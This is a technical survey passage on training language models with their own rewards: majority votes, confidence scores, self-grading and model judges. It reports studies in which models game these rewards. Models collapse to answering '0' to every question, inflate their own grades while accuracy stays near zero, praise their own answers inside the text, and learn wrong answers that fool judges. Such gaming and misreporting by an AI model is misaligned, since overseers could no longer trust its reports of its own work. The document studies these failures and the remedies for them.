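A simple reward of this kind for the Challenger is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the share of the Solver's attempts that agree with the most common answer. A problem on which nine of ten attempts agree earns 0.2, while one on which five of ten agree earns 1. This is meant to keep problems at the edge of the Solver's ability, neither already mastered nor too hard for it to learn from. The Challenger is therefore rewarded for a kind of curiosity, finding what the Solver is unsure about, while the Solver is rewarded for becoming sure.

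*R-Zero* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on maths tests and 7.54 on general reasoning tests. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.81 points on general tests after three rounds.

Aiming for 50% makes the vote less trustworthy than when nearly all attempts agree. If the Solver's attempts split evenly between two answers, the label is little better than a random choice between them. The Challenger could also earn a high reward by writing an ambiguous problem that the Solver reads one way in half its attempts and another way in the rest, which resembles the noisy television problem. CPMobius, a related system from 2026, instead rewards the problem-writer based on changes in the solver's performance, much like the learning-progress bonus for curious agents.

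*Absolute Zero* (2025) avoids the unreliable vote by using programming tasks. One model writes and solves the tasks, and a computer checks its answers by running the code. For example, the model might write a short program and try to predict its output. Running the program gives the true output, even if all of the model's predictions agree on a wrong answer.

That restricts the model to problems a computer can check. *J-Zero* (2026) tries to extend training to tasks with no checkable answer by training a judge model alongside the Challenger and the Solver. It still needs some information from outside the loop, in the form of pairs of better and worse responses prepared in advance.

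## Why does training on one's own confidence help at first and then fail?

A majority-vote reward can only move probability toward answers the model already favours, whether or not they are correct. A short calculation gives the size of the shift.

Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting policy, π is the new one, and β is the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new policy's answers. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

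π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first wins the vote and gets a reward of 1, the others get 0, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the first probability by e² ≈ 7.39, which gives 3.69, and leaves the other two unchanged. Dividing by the total of 4.19 gives new probabilities of 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. Accuracy on this question rises from 50% to 88% if the first answer is correct, but falls from 30% to 7% if the second is correct.

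The table repeats the calculation, using each new policy as the starting point for the next round.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Round 1 | 0.881 | 0.072 | 0.048 |
| Round 2 | 0.982 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| Round 3 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A real update moves only part of the way to the best policy. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, Bingxiang He and colleagues proved that the most common answer's probability still approaches 1, as long as the same answer stays the most common and every update makes some progress. They checked this on four maths problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 attempts per update. The most common answer's share of the attempts rose from between 7% and 15% to about 99% after 50 updates.

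This explains an early gain. If the vote is right on 60% of questions and single attempts are right 45% of the time, complete sharpening raises single-attempt accuracy to 60%, where it would then stay. Accuracy can fall below its starting level only if the answers that win the vote get worse.

### Accuracy rises, then falls

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, on about 17,000 competition maths problems, once with the majority-vote reward and once with the correct answers. On three other sets of competition problems, the model trained on votes at first matched or beat the one trained on correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while its vote reward kept rising.

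Researchers tried to prevent this failure by varying the randomness of the attempts, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of attempts per question, for five rewards. Almost every setting eventually made the model worse. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, which tends to be higher for short answers, the model wrote shorter and shorter answers. When the reward averaged confidence over the tokens, the model padded its answers with repeated text, which is easy to predict. Performance declined most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.

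Self-certainty looked especially stable in these tests but brought little improvement. That stability didn't carry over to other models. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that self-certainty led to collapse in every combination of model and subject they tried. Even a model specialised in maths collapsed after about 200 steps of maths training.

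### One answer for every question

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, looked at what a model writes after it collapses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward on three sets of maths problems. On two sets, it did about as well as a model trained on correct answers, although on one of these it collapsed when training continued past two passes through the problems. On the third and hardest, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then dropped sharply. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every question with a few incoherent words and the final answer 1.

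Rahman and colleagues saw the same thing with science questions. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while under majority voting, then collapsed after about 500 steps and gave 0 as its final answer to every question. They printed two of its attempts from step 846. In one, the model correctly calculated that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, it reached the right formula for the top speed of a wheel. Both attempts then gave 0 as the final answer, and both earned the full reward because all the other attempts gave 0 too.

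A model that solves every problem earns a vote reward of 1 each time, and so does a model that always answers 0. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same response to everything is therefore an optimal policy under this reward. Training is likely to find that policy whenever it is easier to learn than the task. The shift to a single response also violates the sharpening proof's condition that the winning answer stays the same. The winning answer to the sucrose question was presumably near 68.4 grams at first, and it was later 0.

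*No Free Lunch* (Zhang et al., 2025) instead attributes the early gains to learning the right answer format, and the later losses to the disappearance of uncertain connecting words that help the model reason. He et al. object that this explanation can't predict which models will fail. In their tests, base models (those with only the initial stage of training) had higher entropy than fine-tuned versions from the same families, yet collapsed sooner. The science example is also hard to explain this way, since the reasoning survived and only the final answer was wrong.

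### What sets the time of collapse?

The stability of training depends heavily on how many updates the model makes from each batch of attempts. He et al. collected attempts on 64 questions at a time. Training was most stable when they used all 64 questions for a single update. The model collapsed within 20 steps when they split the questions into 64 separate updates, probably because most of those updates used votes from an earlier version of the model.

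More attempts per question also made training collapse sooner. Runs with 32 attempts collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with 8 or fewer got through the whole pass over the data without collapsing. A larger vote identifies the model's most common answer more consistently, so training reinforces that answer more strongly.

A KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. He and colleagues think the penalty and the reward oppose each other without reaching a balance. The formula above suggests a simpler reason. At β = 0.005, the best policy multiplies the winning answer's probability by e²⁰⁰, so the penalty hardly restrains it.

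Whether and how soon training fails also depends on the model. With the same reward and data, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. But for a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on worked reasoning, more than 80% of the rewards were still correct at the end. The larger Qwen3-4B collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B, perhaps because a larger network fits wrong rewards more easily.

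He and colleagues conclude that the model, rather than the engineering, determines when collapse happens. This seems too strong, since changing their training settings moved the collapse from step 20 to about step 1,000. The order in which different models collapsed stayed roughly constant across settings.

### Why small sets of questions are safer

A model trained on very few problems may not collapse at all. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B for 600 updates on random sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 32 and 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

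Their explanation is that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. After 600 updates, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. That difference is small for such different outcomes, so the local effect is probably not the whole explanation.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest another reason, based on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model soon gives the same answer to a question on nearly every attempt. Once all the attempts agree, every advantage is zero and the model stops learning from that question. With a large set, the model keeps getting new questions on which its attempts still disagree. In the runs by He and colleagues, each of 32 problems came up 600 times, while each of 16,384 problems came up about once. A model can't settle on a separate answer for a question it sees only once, so it can raise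 its agreement on unseen questions only through habits that apply to all of them, such as always answering 0.

This also helps explain why the gains in the previous section held up so well. Many of those experiments trained on the test questions themselves, and test sets are usually small.

He and colleagues then tried an extreme case, training the model on 32 problems where more than 40% of its attempts agreed on the same wrong answer. One or two of the votes were right at a few early steps, and none was right after 100 updates. Even so, the model's accuracy rose on AIME 2024 and AMC. It can hardly have learned this from correct answers to the training problems, because the votes were almost never right.

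### How wrong votes can still teach

The sharpening formula treats each question separately, but training on any question changes the network that answers all of them. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this explains why wrong votes do so little damage. In a batch of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In one batch, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

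To compare rewards directly, they stored a compressed gradient for every answer a model gave, which let them compute the update that any reward would have produced from those answers. They measured the similarity of two updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

Even two updates based on correct answers differ if they come from different questions. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the questions in half and used the similarity between the updates from each half as a ceiling.

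| | Correct answers compared with correct answers | Votes compared with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The vote came close to the ceiling on all five models. After correcting for noise from sampling questions, Wilson and colleagues estimated that the cosine between the average vote update and the average correct-answer update was 1, within the margin of error.

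The reason is that the errors point in unrelated directions and largely cancel. If B updates have a typical length s and an average cosine ρ with one another, the length of their sum is

√( B s² (1 + (B − 1)ρ) )

For Qwen3-4B, updates based on correct answers had an average pairwise cosine of about 0.022 on questions where the vote was right. If each update has length 1 (s = 1), 256 of them add up to a length of about 41. Suppose the vote is wrong on 64 other questions, and each error also has length 1. These errors add up to a length of only 8 if they are unrelated, but to 64 if they all point the same way, which is more than the useful signal. The measured average cosine between vote errors was below 0.001, about the same as for a random reward.

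Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct rewards in two ways. One flipped rewards at random. The other flipped about the same number by a shared rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct, which in effect rewards brevity on every question. The table shows the estimated cosine similarity with the correct update for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
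|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Estimates above 1 come from sampling error. Randomly flipping a share ε of the rewards leaves the direction of the average update intact but shrinks it to 1 − 2ε of its original size, which is 40% when ε is 30%. With the shared rule, flipping 30% of the rewards turns the model slightly away from the correct direction.

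Rewards that favour the same kind of answer on every question also did worse than the vote. INTUITOR, which always rewards confidence, had a cosine of 0.90, or 0.97 after adjusting for answer length. On the two Llama models, the adjusted cosine was below 0.8.

Rewarding agreement with the majority vote and rewarding correct answers produced similar updates but not equally good models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 26 steps with each reward. By step 20, single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 24 percentage points with the vote reward and 26 with correct answers. But the accuracy of the majority answer across 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with the vote reward, compared with 84.5% with correct answers. The vote reward mostly made the model give its most common answer more reliably, while training on correct answers also made that answer right more often. If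 the only problem were errors that hadn't yet cancelled out, doubling the batch size should have closed the gap, but it didn't close an earlier version of it.

### Can both accounts be right?

The two accounts are mostly compatible for the early part of training. He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, and its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three. On the rest, it became more confident in the answer it already favoured. But when they trained it on any one of six problems where the reward mostly favoured a wrong answer, it learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. So training can entrench an error on one question while improving the model on others, as Wilson et al. would predict.

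Their theory also predicts that this should stop working when errors push the network the same way on every question, as a habit of answering 0 does. A larger batch doesn't help with these shared-rule errors. The disagreement is about how long the errors stay unrelated. Wilson and colleagues measured them over the first 20 steps, but most of the collapses described here came after hundreds of steps. Over steps 3 to 11, the errors already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated ones would. The model's entropy also rose sharply after step 15, and they didn't analyse that stage.

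None of these studies traced how a shared error takes over. It plausibly starts on hard questions, where a model's attempts scatter over many wrong answers and an answer needs only a few votes to win. Suppose a model answers 0 on 5% of its attempts at every hard question. On some of these questions, 0 will get the most votes by chance. Each time, training makes 0 slightly more likely on all questions, so it wins more votes in the next round. This would explain why training collapsed soonest on the hardest of the three problem sets that Shafayat and colleagues used.

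If this is right, wrong labels are less dangerous than labels that change with the model. An experiment by Rahman and colleagues supports this. Before training, they replaced some correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. They then kept the labels fixed, so the model couldn't raise its reward by answering 0 to every question. Qwen models still improved at maths and science when 70% of the labels were wrong. But Llama models, and a Qwen model working on graph puzzles, got worse once half the labels were wrong.

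### Gains from random rewards

Some of the early improvement may have nothing to do with votes or confidence. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that random or even incorrect rewards sometimes improved Qwen models as much as correct ones. In the milder case described in the previous section, random rewards produced about a third of RENT's average gain.

This is puzzling, because a random reward favours no answer over another. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the updates it produces have no consistent direction, however large the batch. The improvement must therefore come from something else in the training. One possible cause is the limit that GRPO places on the size of each update, which can favour some answers over others regardless of the reward. Another is that some of the test problems may have been in the Qwen models' earlier training data, in which case almost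 any further training might bring out memorised answers.

Better formatting is a third possible explanation, and it also affects training on correct answers. In the correct-answer run by Wilson and colleagues, the share of attempts with a readable final answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps. The share of questions on which the vote was right rose only from 34.4% to 34.8%. At least some of the early improvement in single attempts probably came from finishing the answer properly.

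An improvement over the untrained model is therefore weak evidence that a self-assigned reward carries useful information, especially if the model is a Qwen model. Comparing the reward with a random one, or testing it on another family of models, is more convincing. The gradient measurements are stronger evidence because they include two Llama models and compare each reward directly with the correct one. Gains from random rewards also don't explain collapse, which depends on what the reward favours.

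### Do the proposed repairs last?

Most repairs postpone collapse, and the ones that seem to prevent it have other costs.

| Repair | Result | Effect on collapse |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Collapse about 40 steps later | Delays it |
| Most stable training settings | Collapse after about 1,000 steps | Delays it |
| Stopping early | Keeps the peak accuracy | Avoids it, but ends the learning |
| Training on the easiest third of the problems | No collapse in three passes | Delays it, perhaps for a long time |
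| Training on 128 problems or fewer | No collapse in 600 updates | May prevent it |
| Fixed votes from the starting model | No collapse in the runs tested | Probably prevents it |

Shafayat and colleagues needed correct answers for only 1% of the hard problem set to find a good point to stop training early. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test, so almost any small test with known answers would work. They could also identify the easiest third of the problems without knowing any answers, by picking those on which the model's attempts agreed most often. They warn that collapse could still happen with longer training.

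Fixed votes stop the model from earning reward just by agreeing with itself. If the starting model's vote on a question was 12, answering 0 earns nothing, however many attempts agree on it. Shafayat and colleagues found that this was more stable than updating the votes and gave similar accuracy. But the labels don't improve with the model, and they become less useful as it changes. Wilson and colleagues relabelled their model's answers at step 20 with the original model's votes. The original votes were right on 33% of questions and the current model's on 35%, but the original votes supplied only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for current votes.

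Another idea is to reward answers that hold up when the question is rephrased. Co-rewarding, a 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues, gives an answer one point for matching the vote on the original question and another for matching the vote on a reworded version. This should catch errors that depend on the wording, such as reading "at least five" as "more than five", but it doesn't catch a misconception that survives rewording. A model that always answers 0 would also earn both points, so rephrasing alone can delay this kind of collapse but can't rule it out.

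Selective updating has a similar weakness. The method by Wang and colleagues from the previous section learns more cautiously from close votes, which could slow the spread of a default answer while it wins by small margins. But once every attempt gives that answer, the vote is no longer close and the method treats the answer as reliable.

The problem occurs in programming as well as in maths and science. Wilson and colleagues count *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, a June 2026 study by Jin and colleagues, among those in which models improved and then collapsed. Programming does offer a better training signal than confidence, because a computer can run the code.

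Rahman and colleagues changed the model instead of the reward. Llama 3.2 3B had failed to improve under majority voting. They trained its base version further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 maths problems with fully worked reasoning. After that, majority voting raised its accuracy on maths and science tests. Using the same problems with only the final solutions didn't have this effect. They think the worked reasoning teaches the model to give answers that follow from its reasoning, which makes it less likely to earn rewards by memorising answers. This shows that further training can make majority voting work for a model it previously failed to improve, but the same shortcut to the reward is still available to the model.

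### Using collapse to choose a model

He and colleagues make use of this failure by measuring how long it takes to happen. They train a model on its own votes until fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct, and call the number of steps this takes the Model Collapse Step. The share of correct rewards can fall this low because a model that gives the same wrong answer on every attempt earns a reward of 1 each time, when it should earn 0.

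Across seven models from three families, those that took longer to collapse when trained on their own confidence also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. Under deliberately harsh settings, the seven collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. This test used 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for training all seven with correct answers. A developer could use it to pick the most promising model before a full training run.

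Seven models are a small sample. By He et al.'s own definition, working out how many rewards are right requires knowing the correct answers, although they list not needing those answers as an advantage. A developer without the answers could perhaps watch for the vote becoming unanimous, but that can also happen when a model has learned to answer correctly.

### Checking answers instead of counting them

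He and colleagues tested a reward based on checking each answer rather than on voting. They used Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 100 from 4, 6 and 10 takes some searching, but checking that (4 + 6) × 10 = 100 is easy. The model solved each puzzle, then answered a second prompt asking whether its solution followed the rules and reached the target, and that answer determined the reward.

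With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B both did much better than with a confidence reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the models began to exploit mistakes in their own checking. Accuracy then recovered, with more than half the verdicts correct, and the models kept getting better at the puzzles. Always answering 0 wouldn't work, because a competent check would reject that answer however often the model repeated it.

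The checker still has to be good enough. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B improved with only one of two checking prompts. A version trained to follow instructions improved with both, rising from just over 60% of the puzzles solved to more than 80%. Countdown is also unusually easy to check, since a few lines of arithmetic show whether a solution is right. A model that grades an essay or a medical explanation has no such calculation to rely on, so it may accept a plausible wrong answer.

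## What happens when a model grades its own answers?

A majority vote can't score essays or summaries, because two attempts are almost never identical. The model can instead write a grade for each of its own answers, which works as long as it grades accurately enough.

### From written principles to self-assigned scores

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, was an early use of this idea. In the first stage, a model responds to a prompt meant to elicit something harmful, then criticises and rewrites its response according to a principle from a written list. Developers train the model on the rewritten responses. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of responses using the same principles, and a reward model trained on these comparisons supplies the reward. Humans still provided the comparisons for helpfulness.

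In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had a model grade its own answers during training. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them out of five using written criteria, and was trained to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. The updated model then graded the next round. They reported that both the answers and the grading improved over three rounds. However, much of the evidence for better answers came from grading by GPT-4, which is itself a language model.

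Developers now use written principles for more than self-grading. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, Anthropic's 2022 constitution was a list of principles to sample during training. A later document, made public in late 2025, explains who its model Claude should be and why. Anthropic confirmed that it used supervised training to make its models follow this document.

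Judge models often supply the reward for tasks that have no exact check, such as proofs and open-ended answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that the strongest judges write long critiques and sample them many times, which takes up a large share of the compute in each training step. It also lists judges' weaknesses, including overconfidence and sensitivity to the order of the options. A single token can mislead some of them.

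A model rewarded for the grades it gives its own answers can learn to give higher grades. If training changes only the answers and not the grading, the model can still learn to write answers that get high grades but are no better.

### When the grade is the reward

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied the most direct case, where the model's grade is its reward. They first proved a result about any agent that can control its own score. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent always has an action w that produces a reward of 1, whatever the state of the task. Suppose also that task actions, which affect the score only through the task itself, earn at most r < 1 on average. Then w is better than every task action in every state.

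To prove this, they compare two ways of acting. An agent that always chooses w earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and no policy can earn more. An agent that starts with a task action earns at most r on that step and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. The difference is at least

1/(1 − γ) − [ r + γ/(1 − γ) ] = 1 − r

which is greater than zero. For example, if γ is 0.9 and honest work earns 0.8, always choosing w earns 10, while doing the task once and then choosing w earns 9.8.

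In the self-grading case, each action is an answer plus a grade from 0 to 1. Nonsense with a grade of 1 earns more than a good answer with an honest grade of 0.8. A good answer with a grade of 1 earns as much as the nonsense, so the reward doesn't favour bad answers, but it gives the model no reason to keep producing good ones.

Training can easily find the best policy described in the proof, although the proof doesn't show that it will. Suppose the model's recent grades average 0.7. If it gives one answer 0.9 and another 0.6, training makes the first grade more likely and the second less likely, regardless of how good the answers were. The average rises, and the next update raises it further, even if the model has no plan to cheat.

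Africa and Ting compared three training conditions:

- **Control.** The model answers, and an outside score is the reward.
- **Honest.** The model answers and then grades itself, but the program ignores the grade and uses the outside score.
- **Selfgrade.** The model goes through the same two steps, and its grade is the reward.

Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were trained for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In the Selfgrade condition, where the model's own grade set its reward, Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, its reward and accuracy on summaries were both about 0.20.

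Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 for summaries in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. The second figure is high partly because the accuracy measure, ROUGE, counts how much of a reference summary's wording the model reproduces, so a good summary in different words can score poorly. The difference of 0.37 between the conditions is better evidence, because both used the same prompts and accuracy measure.

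Inflation was only about 0.20 for film reviews in the Selfgrade condition. Africa and Ting suggest that an ambiguous task makes the guaranteed reward from a high grade more attractive early in training. Another, simpler reason may be that no grade can exceed 1, which limits average inflation to one minus accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly therefore can't inflate its grades by more than 0.20 on average.

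Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75% of the problems right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as additive sources of reward. That explanation fits the setup poorly, because a correct answer earned no extra reward in this condition. Training may simply have left Mistral's arithmetic ability intact.

The models were small and the tasks simple. Larger models might resist inflating their grades, or inflate them in ways that are harder to notice. Africa and Ting also warn that ignoring the grade during training may not be enough to prevent inflation if a model understands how people use its grades. Such a model could inflate them to influence whether people deploy it.

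### Rewarding the answer but not the grade

A natural precaution is to base the answer's reward on the grade without rewarding the model for writing a high grade. Zhong (2026) tried this in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* with Qwen3.5-2B, a small Alibaba model. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, including questions about AI risk, its feelings and moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model was then asked for a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. The answer received that number as its reward, while the rating was rewarded only for being a valid number.

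Half of the 60 runs used a plain request for a rating. In the other half, the follow-up told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. Within each half, the runs differed only in their random seed and used the prompts in the same order.

All 60 runs ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed to have feelings, and others wrote about bliss or love for the universe. One wrote like a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but trained versions identified themselves as anything from Llama 3 to the Guardian Angel of China. One run learned to praise its own work inside the answer, calling it "complete and well-structured" and giving itself full marks.

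Under the GRPO formula from earlier, small differences in ratings could grow. Each prompt had a group of 16 answers. If the model gives 15 of them an 8 and the other a 9, the mean is 8.06 and the standard deviation is 0.24. The answer rated 9 has an advantage of about 3.9, and the others have about −0.26. A one-point difference that may be chance therefore strongly trains the model toward whatever was distinctive about that answer. The same network writes the ratings, so the update may also change which answers it rates highly next time.

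The persona selection model, an idea from Anthropic, may help explain why the results look like characters. In this view, a language model learns during initial training to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and the assistant users talk to is one of them. Self-rating might draw different runs toward different characters, though Zhong's experiment doesn't test this.

Many of the trained models claimed to be conscious, and a few claimed to be suffering, whereas the untrained model always denied both. These claims are poor evidence of anything the models experience, since many of the models had also learned to answer "Yes" to any question. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and didn't test most of the design choices separately. The results do suggest that removing the direct incentive for high grades doesn't keep a model's behavior close to what it was before training. Because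 there were no grading criteria, there was also no correct grade for the ratings to drift from.

### More convincing errors

Maths problems do have correct answers, so they can show whether a model's grades still mean anything after training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school problems in two rounds, each with four steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 questions.
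2. The same model judges each answer without seeing the correct one.
3. The program pairs an answer the judge accepted with one it rejected for the same question.
4. The model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

A check that played no part in training compared the final answers with the correct ones. On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The judge was already poor before training, when its error rates imply that only about 28% of the answers it accepted were correct. That share fell to about 21% after training.

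The judge could have become more lenient, since it was the same model that was being trained, or the wrong answers could have become more convincing. To find out, Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade answers from different stages of training. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from the early stage and 89% from the later one, although the number of wrong answers barely changed. The later wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average, with a clean structure and bad arithmetic, so padding doesn't explain the higher acceptance rate.

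When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted, the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by three percentage points. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO.

How wide the gap can get depends on how often the model is wrong. If a is the model's accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m is the share of correct answers it rejects, then

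acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a

The gap can be as large as 0.80 for a model that is right 20% of the time, but no more than 0.10 for one that is right 90% of the time. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a short format with its reasoning mode switched off. With normal reasoning, accuracy on a related test was 84% and the gap was only 0.09. The main result is therefore less alarming for easy problems. But developers usually want to train a model on problems it often gets wrong, where the gap can be largest.

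Programming gave a more natural example. Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs with its normal reasoning, and about 30% of them passed a set of hidden tests. Even before any training, the rate at which it accepted its own programs was 0.275 higher than the pass rate. Zhou then had it write 16 programs for each problem and keep one that it judged correct. The gap between the acceptance and pass rates grew from 0.20 with a single program to 0.59 with 16, but the share of chosen programs that passed the tests only rose from 27% to 29%. Searching for an answer the judge accepts can exploit the judge's mistakes without any change to the model.

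The wording of the judge's instructions also had a large effect. When judging the same programs, Llama 3.1 8B accepted too few under a strict prompt (a gap of −0.11) and too many under a lenient one (a gap of +0.72).

Training doesn't always find these errors. When Zhou repeated the maths experiment with Gemma 3 12B, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs without any gain in accuracy, but acceptance didn't rise in the other two.

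Leniency is a problem even when the judge is a different model. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters against several judges that didn't see the correct answers. At its default setting, a Qwen judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, and the models trained against it learned to answer everything. The researchers therefore also raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only 50% or 35% of those answers. Raising the threshold doesn't change how a judge ranks answers, so if a convincing wrong answer scores above a clumsy correct one, the correct one is rejected first.

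### Why adding judges helps less than expected

If judges make different mistakes, a panel that accepts an answer only when every judge marks it correct should catch most errors. Zhou tested this by having other models grade the wrong answers from the maths experiment.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
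| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

The table shows the run in which the panel did best. Across three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training. Adding the panel worked little better than using only the strictest judge, Llama, which accepted 57% of the wrong answers in the run shown.

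If the three judges made independent mistakes, the panel would have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92 ≈ 47% of the wrong answers. The actual figure was higher because the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers. Zhou attributes this to all three responding to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers look sloppy, so every judge rejects them, and half look polished, so every judge accepts them. Each judge accepts 50% of the wrong answers, and so does the panel. If training then makes all the wrong answers look polished, the panel accepts them all.

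Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, accepted 85% of them, up from 56%. Accuracy didn't change. The model had learned to make errors that convince judges in general.

### Answering before judging

Qwen3-4B could solve about 93% of these maths problems, but as a judge it accepted most of the wrong answers. Even when told to recompute the solution and reject the answer if unsure, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers on a set of 128 questions.

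Zhou then made the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the one under review. The program accepted the reviewed answer only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the reviewed answer throughout. With a Llama judge, the share also fell, to 3.5%. Hiding the reviewed answer until the judge had written its own also brought the rate down to about 1%, while the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

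A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it reaches the same wrong answer, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. At 93% accuracy, the limit is 7%. An independent judge's rate would usually be lower, because two wrong solutions often give different numbers. If the correct answer is 48 and the model wrote 52, a judge that wrongly gets 36 still rejects 52. The 71.9% rate under the recompute prompt is far above the limit, which suggests that seeing the model's answer influenced the judge's own solution.

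Zhou attributes the improvement to having the judge commit to its own answer first, but some of the benefit may come from exact matching or extra reasoning. With the recompute prompt, the judge still wrote a score, whereas the new method accepted an answer only if it matched the judge's. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems without seeing the answer also had reasoning switched on and up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had 256.

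This kind of verdict also worked as a training reward. In three repeats of the self-training experiment, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Blocking the shortcut stopped the scores from rising falsely, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same after two short rounds of training.

The method fails when the judge can't solve the problem. On the programming tasks, Zhou had judges commit to a solution before reviewing the 16 programs written for each problem. The table shows the gap between acceptance and accuracy for the chosen program.

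| Judge | Ordinary judging | Commits to a solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.38 | 0.23 |

The smaller judge got worse because most of its own solutions were wrong. Making it write a complete program instead of a sketch of the algorithm didn't help. The larger judge improved but still accepted many faulty programs. A 14B judge did no better than the 8B one when both had to commit to a solution before judging.

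The method also works only when a program can check whether two answers match. Two good summaries or essays may share few words, so a judge that writes its own first can't reject every one that differs from it. Zhou suggests that judges could commit to a set of criteria or to tests that a computer can run, but leaves this to future work. There is no equally simple remedy for the summaries in Africa and Ting's experiment, where inflation was worst.

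Like the fixed votes in the previous section, a committed answer is a target the model can't change. But if the judge and the model share a misconception, they may independently reach the same wrong answer, and training will reinforce it.

### Systems that contain their own judge

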